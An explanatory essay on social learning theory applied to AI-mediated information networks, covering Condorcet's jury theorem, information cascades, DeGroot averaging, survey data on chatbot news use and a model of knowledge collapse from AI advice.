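# When Societies Can Still Learn the Truth Through AI-Mediated Information Networks

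## What it means for a society to learn the truth, and where AI now stands

Social learning means forming beliefs from what other people say and do, as well as from one's own evidence. Most of what people know about medicine, the climate or a distant war comes from social learning, since few can run a drug trial or visit the front. In the theory of social learning, economists, mathematicians and philosophers study when a population that learns this way comes to believe the truth, and when it settles on something false. Software now mediates many of the ways people get evidence and learn from each other. Algorithms order the posts people see, chatbots answer their questions, and language models write some of what they read.

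### The parts of a learning problem

Researchers in this field share a small vocabulary, which *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014), a survey for mathematicians, sets out in general form. The agents are the people trying to learn a fact, and that fact is called the state. In the simplest case it is a yes-or-no matter, such as whether a treatment works. Each agent receives a private signal, a piece of evidence that is informative but can mislead. For example, a doctor who tries the treatment on a dozen patients will usually see the right result, but can see the wrong one by chance. A network records who observes whom, and its links can be one-way, as when a million people read a columnist who reads none of them. An agent's belief is their current estimate of the state. If all the agents' beliefs settle on the same value, that value is the consensus.

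A consensus is usually judged against the efficient benchmark, the belief people would hold if they pooled all their signals without loss. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a simple version of this benchmark in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a theoretical paper on AI systems that learn from the people they inform. In their model, person i receives the signal sᵢ = θ + εᵢ, where θ is the state and εᵢ is a random error that averages zero. Because all signals are equally reliable, the best way to combine them is a plain average, θ̂ = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n. If the population settles on the consensus p*, the learning gap is the distance |p* − θ̂|.

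Suppose a treatment actually shortens an illness by 4 days, and three doctors, judging from their own patients, estimate 3, 4 and 8 days. The efficient benchmark is the equally weighted average, 5 days. After the doctors talk, two of them defer to the first, who is senior, so her estimate gets half the weight and theirs get a quarter each. The consensus is then 4.5 days, and the learning gap is half a day. The consensus is closer to the truth than the benchmark here, but only by luck. If the doctors' errors are independent and of similar size, equal weighting has on average a third of the squared error of a single doctor, while the unequal weights have three eighths. The benchmark measures how well a group used the evidence it had, so a population can close its learning gap completely and still be wrong because it had too little evidence.

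Even small groups with every reason to pool what they know often fail to do it. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three people choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job in an online chat. Each group held ten ratings of every candidate: four that all members saw, and two that only one member saw for each of the three members. The right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings, but the ratings each member saw pointed to a wrong candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by combining them. The choice supported by all ten ratings is a small-scale version of the efficient benchmark. Of the 46 groups that worked unaided, 15 (32.6%) voted for it unanimously. On average, the unaided groups brought up only 1.7 of the six privately held ratings of the right candidate.

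Other groups had help from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Without access to the correct answer, it summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested alternatives when a consensus seemed to be forming early. Of these groups, 56.5% chose the right candidate, and the figure was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

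### Agreement, accuracy, confidence and polarization

Some of that gain may have come from members agreeing more readily, and only some from better use of the evidence. A group counted as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate. The facilitator raised the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate more than fourfold, and the odds of a correct unanimous vote 2.7-fold. When the model wrote to the whole group, members disclosed more of their private ratings of the best candidate (2.3 on average). When it wrote to members individually, disclosure hardly changed (1.9, a difference that chance could explain), but accuracy rose just as much.

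Agreement and accuracy need separate measures. Mossel and Tamuz ask three questions of every model they survey: whether each agent's view settles down, whether all agents settle on the same view, and whether that view matches the true state of the world. Only the last counts as learning. In the first model they analyse, where people repeatedly average the views around them, people always agree eventually, but whether they learn the truth depends on the shape of the network.

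Confidence is also different from accuracy. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found that social influence made people's estimates more alike and people more confident, without improving the group's estimate. It also pushed the true value towards the edge of the range of estimates, so the range would have misled an outsider who used it to locate the answer. Being persuaded is not a sign of being right either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that, without feedback, an always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and an always-right one 38%.

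Polarization, the distance between opposed camps, is the outcome people most readily mistake for a failure to learn. Suppose half the residents of a town correctly believe that a treatment works and the other half believe that it does not. If the first half adopts the second half's view, polarization falls to zero, but everyone is now wrong. Polarization can also rise while a population learns, because some people move from a shared error to the truth before others do. Showing that a change to a platform lowered polarization therefore does not establish whether it helped people learn the truth.

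### Why crowds can know more than their members

The classic reason to expect a population to learn the truth is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct option. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is wrong tells you nothing about whether another is. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

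The arithmetic is easy to follow for three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little better than any one voter. Eleven such voters get to about 75%. For 101 voters the sum runs over every possible count of correct votes from 51 upwards,

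P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101, and it comes to about 98%. On average 60.6 of the 101 vote correctly, and the count typically strays from that by about five votes either way. To lose the majority it would have to stray by ten. Nobody in the crowd knows more than before; counting the votes together has turned 60% into 98%.

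The result depends on both premises. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, as can happen when the available evidence is misleading, the same calculation gives the crowd a 2% chance of being right. Shared errors also undermine the result, even when each voter is competent. If 101 people all rely on the same report, they are all wrong whenever the report is wrong, so their votes carry no more information than one vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the claim that huge groups become infallible as untenable, and considers the weaker claim, that larger groups tend to do better, the one worth defending.

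Condorcet's theorem assumes that someone counts the votes, and it doesn't require voters to talk to each other. In a society, there is usually no one to count. People learn what others think by reading and listening, and revise their own views as they go, so any pooling of opinions happens within the network.

### Three places for AI in the network

An AI intermediary is any AI system that selects, summarises or writes what people read about the world, or answers their questions about it. These systems affect an information network in quite different ways.

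A feed ranker is the algorithm that selects which posts or videos a user of a social platform sees, and in what order. It acts on the links between people. When one person posts the result of a trial, someone connected to them may never see it because other posts scored higher. The ranker can also create links that nobody chose by showing users posts from strangers. It can change what a population learns without writing any content, because it controls which signals travel and how far.

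Chatbots, and the AI-written summaries that search engines now place above their results, add a new source to the network, one with unusually wide reach. A well-connected person might inform a few thousand others, while a popular chatbot answers nearly everyone who asks, on nearly every subject, in much the same voice. Acemoglu and colleagues model such a system as one extra node that takes in a weighted average of the population's beliefs and sends a single answer back to everyone. This simplifies a good deal, since real chatbots also draw on documents and answer different people differently, but it captures that a chatbot is linked to almost everyone.

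AI-written articles, posts and reviews, along with AI-run accounts, add many new nodes to the network that look to readers like more members of the public. But an AI account that praises a treatment has not treated any patients, and it adds no signal of its own unless its text is based on someone's observation.

Some products span these categories. A search page may show a written summary above a ranked list, and a social platform may offer a chatbot beside its feed. The effect on learning depends on which job the system is doing when someone reads.

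### How many people get their news this way

The best regular measure of all this is the yearly Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. The 2026 edition draws on an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*, social media and video networks have for the first time overtaken both television news and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used way of getting news. The most common route to news therefore now runs through feed rankers. The figures on chatbots come from a chapter of the same report, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), and those on search summaries come from an earlier Reuters Institute survey in six countries, *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). The percentages have different bases, and several are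 easy to misread if the base is ignored.

| What people say | Share | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| They watch online news video every week | 77% | All respondents, 2026 |
| They use an AI chatbot for news every week | 10% (7% in 2025) | All respondents, 2026 |
| AI is their main source of news | 1% | All respondents, 2026 |
| They trust most news most of the time | 37% | All respondents, 2026 |
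| They trust news from AI chatbots | 20% | All respondents, 2026 |
| They trust news from AI chatbots | 44% | Chatbot users, 2026 |
| They trust news from AI chatbots | 17% | Non-users, 2026 |
| They always or often click through to the news source from a chatbot | 4% | All respondents in 27 markets, non-users included, 2026 |
| They always or often click through from a search engine | 19% | The same |
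| They always or often click through from social media | 17% | The same |
| They saw an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week | 54% | Respondents in six countries, 2025 |
| They consistently click through from such answers | About a third | People who see them, six countries, 2025 |

The 4% is the figure most likely to be misread. It is a share of all respondents, including the large majority who never ask a chatbot for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, an online news report on the survey, puts it in the same sentence as the trust of "active users", so a reader could easily conclude that only one chatbot user in 25 ever looks at a source. Only 9% of people in those 27 markets use chatbots for news, so 4% of all respondents is roughly four in nine of those users, or anywhere from about 37% to 53% once rounding in the two published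 figures is considered. The gap between 4% for chatbots and 19% for search mostly reflects how many more people use search for news. It does not show that people reading a chatbot's answer are less inclined to check it.

People who click through from chatbots seem to have different motives from those who click through from search or social media. They are less likely to say they want more detail (51%, against 59% for search and 60% for social media) and more likely to say they want to verify the news or find out about its source. These findings are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that they may misstate what people do in practice.

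Standalone chatbots are thus still a minor route to news, and their use is uneven. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group, 5% in the oldest, and 18% among the heaviest followers of news. If those followers also talk about the news most, chatbot answers will reach more people than the 10% who use chatbots for news each week. Users mostly do more than fetch headlines. Some 42% ask follow-up questions, and 33% hand over part of their own judgment by asking the chatbot how reliable a news source is.

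The 10% figure for weekly chatbot use leaves out AI search summaries, which reach far more people. More than half of the respondents in the six-country survey had seen one within a week, usually without having asked for an AI answer, and half of those who see them say they trust them. The chatbot and summary figures are not strictly comparable, since the searches could be about anything and Google turns its summaries off for some queries about breaking news. Still, weekly chatbot use alone greatly understates AI's role in how people get information.

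### From evidence to settled belief

A signal must pass through several stages before it can improve what a population believes, and an AI intermediary can help or harm at each one. Later stages cannot restore what earlier ones lost. For example, if nobody runs a trial, no method of weighing opinions can recover its result. The stages come from theory, which gives little indication of how often each one fails in practice. Mossel and Tamuz think such models are at most allegories of real networks, so experiments and field data are needed to show what AI does at each stage below.

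1. Evidence gathered. Someone has to run the trial, visit the site or count the cases, even when a ready-made answer is a few seconds away.
2. Evidence passed on. The result has to reach people who did not see it for themselves, including when it is dull or unwelcome. Feed rankers act here.
3. Evidence stated. A chatbot or search summary that reports the result has to get it right, and must not bend it towards what the person asking already believes.
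4. Evidence interpreted. Readers need a roughly correct idea of how the evidence came to them. Ten stories of recovery mean little if a filter has removed the failures.
5. Evidence weighted. No source should move the consensus by much more than the evidence behind it warrants.
6. Evidence fed back. An AI system that learns from what people write should not take its own earlier answers, repeated by its users, for fresh observations.
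7. Evidence contested. Rival answers have to survive long enough for someone to test them, and the worse ones then have to give way.

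## Choosing a model of how people learn from one another

How much harm an AI intermediary can do at each of these stages depends on how people learn from one another. Theorists have several models of this, with very different requirements for reaching the truth. In one, perfectly rational people can get stuck on a wrong answer after only two of them have chosen. In another, people who merely average their friends' opinions with their own evidence are certain to reach the truth eventually. An assessor has to decide which model fits the network, mostly by answering three questions.

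1. Do people see only what others chose, or also their reasons? A download count shows choices, while a review that describes what the writer tried and what happened gives reasons.
2. Do people make up their minds once, or keep revising? A patient decides once whether to have an operation, but may revise a view about climate change for decades.
3. Does new evidence keep arriving? Investigators of an old fire have only the traces that survived it, while a drug in daily use produces new evidence every week.

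Sequential choice is the model to use when people choose once and see only earlier choices. When people keep revising their beliefs, the model to use is repeated averaging if the evidence is fixed, or averaging with fresh signals if new evidence keeps coming in. When people can see all of one another's reasons, little modelling is needed, because the evidence accumulates and a large population that reads it correctly settles on the truth.

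### How a cascade starts

Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the first models of sequential choice in 1992. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the three decades of work that followed, starting from an example simple enough to work through by hand.

In a medical example, doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a new treatment, which at the start is equally likely to work or not. Each doctor's own patients give her a private signal that is right two thirds of the time. She sees every earlier doctor's choice, but not the signal behind it. If her evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own signal.

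A favourable signal is twice as likely if the treatment works (2/3) as if it does not (1/3), so it doubles the odds that the treatment works. An unfavourable signal halves those odds.

1. The first doctor has only her own signal, and follows it. Suppose she adopts. Everyone can tell that her signal was favourable, so the odds are now 2 to 1.
2. If the second doctor's signal is also favourable, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and he adopts. If it is unfavourable, they fall back to even, and he follows his own signal and rejects. Either way, his choice reveals his signal.
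3. Suppose he adopts. The third doctor faces odds of 4 to 1 before she considers her own patients. An unfavourable signal would only bring them down to 2 to 1, so she adopts whatever her signal is.
4. The fourth doctor knows that the third would have adopted in any case. Her choice tells him nothing, so he too faces odds of 4 to 1 and adopts. So does everyone after him.

From the third doctor on, everyone is in a cascade, meaning they copy earlier choices and ignore their own signals. Each doctor acts sensibly, but the thousandth learns no more from the others than the third did.

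To find how often a cascade is wrong, take the doctors in pairs. Both signals in a pair are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both are wrong with probability 1/9. In the other 4/9 of cases the signals conflict and cancel out, and the next pair starts again from even odds. The share of cascades that are wrong is therefore

(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5.

A doctor on her own would be wrong one time in three, so copying does help. But a majority vote of 101 such doctors, each following her own signal, would be wrong less than once in a thousand. Cascades also start quickly, within the first ten doctors' choices in 98% of cases.

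The one-in-five figure depends on how doctors break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues have them toss a coin, which makes the second doctor's choice a less reliable guide to his signal. By their formula, 2/7 of cascades (about 29%) are then wrong. People who break ties by following their own evidence give everyone after them better information.

A good public source can make later doctors wrong more often. Suppose all the doctors first read the same published verdict, which is right 70% of the time, slightly more often than any one doctor's signal. The first doctor trusts it over a contrary signal of her own, and so does everyone after her. The cascade begins at once, and it is wrong 30% of the time instead of 20%. Later doctors gain from the verdict only if it is right more than 80% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a general tendency for better information at the start to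 make people abandon their own signals sooner, which leaves less information for those who come later. An AI-written answer that everyone reads before looking at their own evidence could have the same effect, even if it is more accurate than the typical reader.

Cascades are also fragile, because each rests on only two signals' worth of evidence. If someone publishes one contrary signal as strong as a single doctor's, the odds drop from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. The next doctor's choice then depends on her own patients again, so learning resumes.

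A yes-or-no choice, such as whether to press a like button, blocks learning in this model because it hides most of what a person knows. If each doctor instead announced how likely she thought it was that the treatment worked, the others could work out her signal. Adding a few more options helps, though not steadily. In a version where signals are right 70% of the time and people choose a number between 0 and 1, the typical error of the choice they settle on is about 0.39 with two options, 0.5 with three, and below 0.2 with five. Three options do worse than two because, to avoid a large error, the first person picks the middle one whatever her signal, so the others learn nothing from her choice.

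One real case in the survey concerns kidney transplants. American hospitals offer a donated kidney to patients in queue order, so a patient who receives an offer knows that everyone ahead has refused it. In a 2010 study of US transplant records, Juanjuan Zhang found strong evidence that patients take earlier refusals as a sign of poor quality and become more likely to refuse in turn, so good kidneys go to waste. This does not establish that patients disregard their own doctors' advice altogether, as people in a pure cascade would.

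### Strong evidence and a widening set of sources

Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that a sequence of rational people who see all earlier choices will learn the truth if and only if their private signals are unbounded, meaning that there is no upper limit to how strong the signals can be. However confident the crowd is, there is then some chance that the next person has evidence strong enough to justify going against it. Such a break is very informative, and each further person who conforms adds a little confirmation.

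Signals in the doctors' example are bounded because the strongest one only doubles the odds. Once the crowd's odds pass 2 to 1, nobody's evidence can overturn them. If the strongest possible signal multiplied the odds by 1,000, people would go on using their evidence until the crowd's odds reached about 1,000 to 1, and they would be wrong at most about once in a thousand. In practice, the condition is therefore a matter of degree. As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, no data could distinguish a world with extremely rare, extremely strong signals from one that has none. It is more useful to ask how strong a piece of evidence an ordinary member of the network might come across, and whether others would notice if that person acted on it. Even with unbounded signals, learning can also be so slow that an observer could not tell it from a cascade.

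Few people see everyone else's choices. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, which a journal published in 2011, let each person see only some of those who chose earlier. (Daron Acemoglu also worked on the model of AI aggregation, with different colleagues.) They call a group excessively influential if it is finite and an endless stream of later people have, with some lasting probability, no source outside it except their own signals. A network without such a group has expanding observations. In symbols, if Nₙ is the set of people whom person n observes, then for every fixed K

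P(Nₙ ⊆ {1, …, K}) → 0 as n grows.

However strong its signals, the population can be sure to learn only if it has expanding observations. If signals are also unbounded, the probability that later people choose correctly approaches 1. The proof uses the fact that anyone can copy a person they see, and can do slightly better by departing from that choice whenever their own evidence is strong enough. These improvements accumulate if the people being observed come from later and later in the sequence.

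The condition can hold even when one person is heavily overrepresented. Suppose everyone sees the first person and one other, picked at random from those who have already chosen. Observations still expand, and rational people learn because they know whom they are watching and discount accordingly. Learning is blocked when people have nobody else to watch. If a large share of people relied entirely on a chatbot trained once, on a fixed body of text, they would be in much the same position as people who watch only the first K choosers.

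With bounded signals, people in most common networks fail to learn the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues found exceptions in which some people happen to see nobody else's choices. In one example, person n sees no earlier choices with probability 1/n and sees all of them otherwise. People who see no choices follow their own signals, which gives everyone else independent evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues call them "sacrificial lambs" because they don't benefit from others' choices. Their share of the population shrinks toward zero, but their number grows without limit, so those who can see others eventually learn the truth. That number grows very slowly, though, with an average of about seven among the first thousand people and 14 among the first million.

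### When people mistake copies for evidence

These results assume that people work out exactly what each choice reveals, which can require strange behaviour. Suppose Ben and Carol each hear Ann's opinion and combine it with their own evidence, and Dan then hears all three. If Dan adds the three opinions, he counts Ann's evidence three times, because Ben's and Carol's opinions already include it. To count it once, he has to add Ben's and Carol's opinions and subtract Ann's, which few people would think to do.

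*Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) models naive learners, who treat every earlier choice as if it reflected only that person's private signal. They give early choices far too much weight because they count the later choices those influenced as independent evidence. On almost all networks, the population can end up certain of the wrong answer, and more links make this more likely. For rational learners, extra links should do little harm.

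Dasaratha and He (2019) then tested the prediction on people in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*. In networks of 40, 1,040 online participants guessed in turn which of two equally likely states, "left" or "right", was true. Each had a private signal that gave the right answer 69.15% of the time. Participants had a 25% chance of seeing any given earlier guess in the 130 sparse networks and a 75% chance in the 130 dense ones. The researchers had committed in advance to comparing the last eight people in each network, who had the most earlier guesses to learn from.

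| | Sparse networks | Dense networks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing each earlier guess | 25% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the last eight people | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Gain over using one's own signal alone | 8.73 percentage points | 4.12 percentage points |
| The same gain in relative terms, as published | 12.6% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy when one of the last eight went against their own signal | 81.9% | 71.3% |

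The published figure of 5.7% should be nearer 6%, since the difference is 4.12 points on a base of 69.15%. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The last eight people went against their own signals 138 times in the sparse networks and 136 times in the dense ones. Those in dense networks were wrong more often when they did this, so the guesses they saw were a worse guide. Fully rational people in the same positions in a dense network would have been right at least 96.8% of the time.

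People in the middle of the sequence did slightly better in dense networks, and density made no significant difference over all 40 positions. A follow-up experiment supports double counting as the explanation for the last participants' lower accuracy in dense networks. In it, the last participants saw only guesses that people had made alone, so none were copied, and those who saw more guesses were more accurate (72.5% against 68.2%). Nobody ranked or selected what participants saw in either experiment, so the results apply to AI feeds only by analogy. But they suggest checking whether a feature that shows people more of what others think is drawing on people who had already seen each other's views.

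Simple habits can help a population learn. *Sequential Naive Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank, 2021) studies people who use the share of earlier choices as their starting belief, update it correctly on their own signal, and then choose each option with a probability equal to their belief in it. If signals are right two thirds of the time and 70 of 100 earlier doctors adopted, the next doctor adopts with probability 82% after a favourable signal and 54% after an unfavourable one, so her choice still carries information about her signal. If everyone behaves this way, the population learns the truth even with bounded signals, where rational people fail. Each doctor chooses less well than she could because she sometimes picks the option she thinks is worse, but this inconsistency lets others keep learning from earlier choices.

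### Repeated averaging

People who discuss a question for months do not choose once in a queue. The standard model for them comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who proposed it in 1974. In DeGroot updating, each person repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs they hear, usually including their own:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

Here xⱼ(t) is person j's belief in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives it. Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change.

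The three doctors in the earlier example estimated 3, 4 and 8 days. The first gives half the weight to her own view and a quarter to each colleague's. The other two each give half to the first doctor's view and half to their own.

| Round | First doctor | Second doctor | Third doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| Limit | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

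Two conditions together guarantee a consensus. The network must be strongly connected, meaning that every person's opinion can reach every other person, directly or through others. Opinions must also not swap back and forth forever. If the first doctor listened only to the other two and they listened only to her, her estimate would alternate between 6 and 3 while theirs alternated between 3 and 6. In a strongly connected network, one person giving some weight to their own current view is enough to prevent this.

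The consensus is Σⱼ πⱼ xⱼ(0), where πⱼ is person j's influence weight, the share of the consensus that comes from their starting belief. The influence weights add up to 1 and satisfy πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢ wᵢⱼ, so people are influential to the extent that other influential people listen to them. The doctors' weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which is why their learning gap is half a day. More rounds of discussion would not close the gap, because averaging only recombines the opinions people started with. In a large population, the consensus approaches the truth only if every person's influence weight shrinks towards zero.

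The model is crude, but it describes people fairly well. In an experiment with 665 people in 19 villages in Karnataka, India, Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri found that it matched the groups' behavior better than a model of fully rational learning did.

It omits confidence. In *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan, 2018), people share both their estimates and how sure they are of them. Suppose the three doctors listen to each other equally, but the third has treated four times as many patients as either colleague. If they share only their estimates, they settle on 5 days. If they also share how much evidence each has, they settle on (3 + 4 + 4 × 8)/6 = 6.5 days, which is the efficient benchmark here. An AI summary that reports everyone's conclusion in the same assured tone removes the information needed to weight the estimates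 this way. But people in this model also treat repeated opinions as new evidence. After a second round of talk, the doctors are as confident as if together they had treated three times as many patients as they really had, and after a third round, nine times as many.

### Averaging with fresh signals

Averaging does much better if evidence keeps arriving. In *Non-Bayesian social learning* (Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues, 2012), each person receives a new private signal every round, updates their own belief by Bayes' rule, and then averages the result with their neighbours' latest beliefs. Someone who thinks a treatment has a 50% chance of working moves to 67% after a favourable signal like those in the cascade example. If she then gives equal weight to her own belief and that of a friend who says 20%, she ends the round at about 43%.

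Everyone's belief in the truth approaches 100% under four conditions:

1. The network is strongly connected.
2. Everyone gives at least some weight to their own new evidence.
3. At least one person starts out thinking that the truth is possible.
4. For every false answer, at least one person receives signals that can, over time, tell it apart from the truth.

People can learn the truth without understanding the network or knowing who has the good evidence. Influence also doesn't matter in the long run, which is the sharpest contrast with DeGroot's model. Even if the most persuasive people have the least informative signals, the constant flow of evidence eventually corrects their errors. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and a population can hold a harmful belief for years before it learns the truth.

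Of these conditions, an AI system could most easily break the first. Jadbabaie and colleagues give an example with two people. One receives conclusive evidence in every round, but gives some weight to the other, who has no useful evidence and never hears from her. If that weight is 20% and the uninformed person's belief in the truth stays at 50%, the informed person's belief stays at 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, however much evidence she sees. A chatbot that millions consult, but that takes in nothing new from them or from the world, could keep a population from becoming certain of the truth in the same way.

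The fourth condition shows that people can lose information when they share beliefs instead of evidence. Suppose two people each see a series of heads and tails. Their results always match if one theory is true and always differ if the other is, so comparing a single pair of results would settle the question. But each person alone sees heads half the time under either theory, so neither learns anything from their own results, and averaging their beliefs adds no information about which theory is true.

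Real networks also change over time, and feed rankers change them daily. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning on Random Digraphs with Aperiodically Varying Network Connectivity* (Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri, 2020) shows that people can still learn the truth when links vary at random, under fairly mild conditions on how the network stays connected over time. Reshuffling links is therefore not a problem in itself, but a ranker could cause one by indefinitely withholding the same evidence from the same people.

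### Questions to put to a network

An assessor may need more than one model for the same subject. For example, sales of a new supplement look like sequential choice, while discussion of its side effects looks like averaging with fresh signals. Some communities also test whatever currently looks best, so they need disagreement to last long enough for someone to try the alternative. The table restates the conditions as questions about an AI-mediated network.

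| Question | Where it matters most | What happens if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone still gathering new evidence, and giving it weight? | Averaging with fresh signals | Discussion only remixes the old evidence, errors included |
| Can evidence from any part of the network reach every other part, including the sources that most people consult? | Both averaging models | Groups settle on different answers, or a source that never updates holds everyone back |
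| Do people see reasons and confidence as well as conclusions? | Sequential choice | A cascade can start after two choices |
| Could one person's evidence be strong enough to overturn the common view? | Sequential choice | Later people ignore what they find out for themselves |
| Do people keep gaining sources outside one small, fixed group? | Sequential choice in a network | The errors of that group become permanent |
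| Do some people form a view before they see the crowd's answer or the AI's? | Sequential choice with bounded signals | No independent evidence enters once a cascade begins |
| Do people know how their evidence was selected, and which opinions are copies? | Sequential choice by naive learners | More links can make people less accurate |
| Is every source's influence small? | Repeated averaging | One source's error moves the whole consensus |
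| Does the AI learn from new observations, and not from its own earlier answers? | Any model in which the AI updates | The same evidence counts again in every round |
| Does disagreement last long enough for someone to test the rival answer? | Communities that choose what to test | The better answer can disappear before anyone tries it |

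## Is anyone still gathering new evidence?

A network can only pool evidence that someone has collected, so the first thing to check is whether people are still collecting it. In the model of averaging with fresh signals, people reach the truth because they keep observing the world and give some weight to what they see. AI could lead people to stop observing even if it misleads no one. A programmer who gets a working fix from a chatbot in ten seconds has little reason to spend the afternoon finding out why her code failed. Other programmers then miss out on whatever she would have learned and written up.

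### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this process with two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works and which drugs treat it, is useful to a whole community. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms and history, concerns a single case. The two are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is better.

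A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and also learns something about the disease that other doctors could use. But her reward comes from treating the patient well, and her contribution to medicine is too small for her to gain anything from it. If an AI adviser accurately tells her what is wrong with the patient, she no longer has a reason to work through the case herself. In the baseline version of the model, the AI adds nothing to general knowledge, so medicine loses what she would have contributed.

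General knowledge also goes out of date, because new diseases appear and new treatments replace old ones. Let X be the stock of public knowledge, measured as the precision of the community's best estimate (one divided by the variance of its error). If people add evidence E in each period, and S is the variance that the drift of the world adds between periods, then

1/X(t + 1) = S + 1/(X(t) + E).

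The stock stops changing when new evidence offsets the drift, at X = (−E + √(E² + 4E/S))/2. With S = 0.1 and E = 2, it settles at 3.58. Suppose AI advice then leads people to halve their effort, so E = 1. The stock falls to 3.14 after one period and 2.93 after two, and eventually settles at 2.70.

If effort fell by half and stayed there, the damage would be limited. A task in the model goes well only if the community's estimate is within one unit of the truth, and the chance of that falls from 94% to 90% when the stock falls from 3.58 to 2.70.

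### How a decline can feed on itself

Effort then falls further, because working out the details of a case is less useful when general knowledge is poor. The drop in effort lowers the stock of general knowledge again. This process ends in the collapse state, where X = 0 and nobody makes any effort. Each person may still get accurate advice about their own case, but they can't do anything useful with it.

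Whether a society slides into that state depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises. In the model, the cost of effort e is eᵅ/α. The exponent α determines the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. Collapse becomes a trap if the elasticity is above 4, that is, if α is below 1.25.

The number 4 comes from comparing how fast the required evidence and people's effort fall as the stock shrinks. When the stock X is very small, maintaining it takes evidence of about S × X², so half the stock needs only a quarter of the evidence. The reward for effort is then proportional to √X, so halving the stock cuts the reward by 29%. If the elasticity is 2, people halve their effort, which still leaves more than the quarter required, and the stock recovers. If the elasticity is 5, effort drops to 18% of its former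 level, which is too little, and the stock keeps shrinking.

A simplified version with an elasticity of 5 shows how suddenly this can happen. New evidence is E = k × G(X)⁵, where G(X) is the chance that the community's estimate is close enough to the truth (the 94% and 90% above) and k falls as AI advice improves. The drift S is still 0.1.

| k | Where the stock settles if it starts high | Stock below which it drains away to zero |
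|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 3.58 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Any level |

AI advice good enough to reduce the reward for effort by 18% would move this society from the first row to the second. A 29% reduction would move it to the third, where knowledge vanishes whatever its starting level. Between those two reductions, at a k of about 0.69, the stock of knowledge drops from roughly 0.6 to zero, with no stable level in between. People in a society close to that point would see little warning in its current stock of knowledge.

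More accurate personal advice therefore improves each person's decisions now but reduces the general knowledge available to those who decide later. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, the loss eventually outweighs the gain. Once advice is good, further accuracy improves decisions very little, while general knowledge has become scarce and each further loss of it does more harm. This result holds even when the elasticity is below 4, although general knowledge then disappears only in the limit of perfect advice.

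Better pooling has no such drawback. If more people can see each contribution, the same effort adds more to shared knowledge, which makes effort more worthwhile. But the protection grows slowly. The accuracy that advice can reach before society's knowledge collapses rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who share what they learn, so each tenfold increase in that number raises the limit by about the same amount.

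### How far to trust the assumptions

General knowledge can fall to zero only if context-specific knowledge is worthless on its own. That assumption is too strong for many decisions. For example, a patient with diabetes can benefit from a correct insulin dose without knowing any physiology. If knowledge about one's own case has even a little value by itself, people will make some effort to learn even when general knowledge is zero. Their effort adds evidence, so general knowledge won't stay at zero, though it could still get stuck at a low level.

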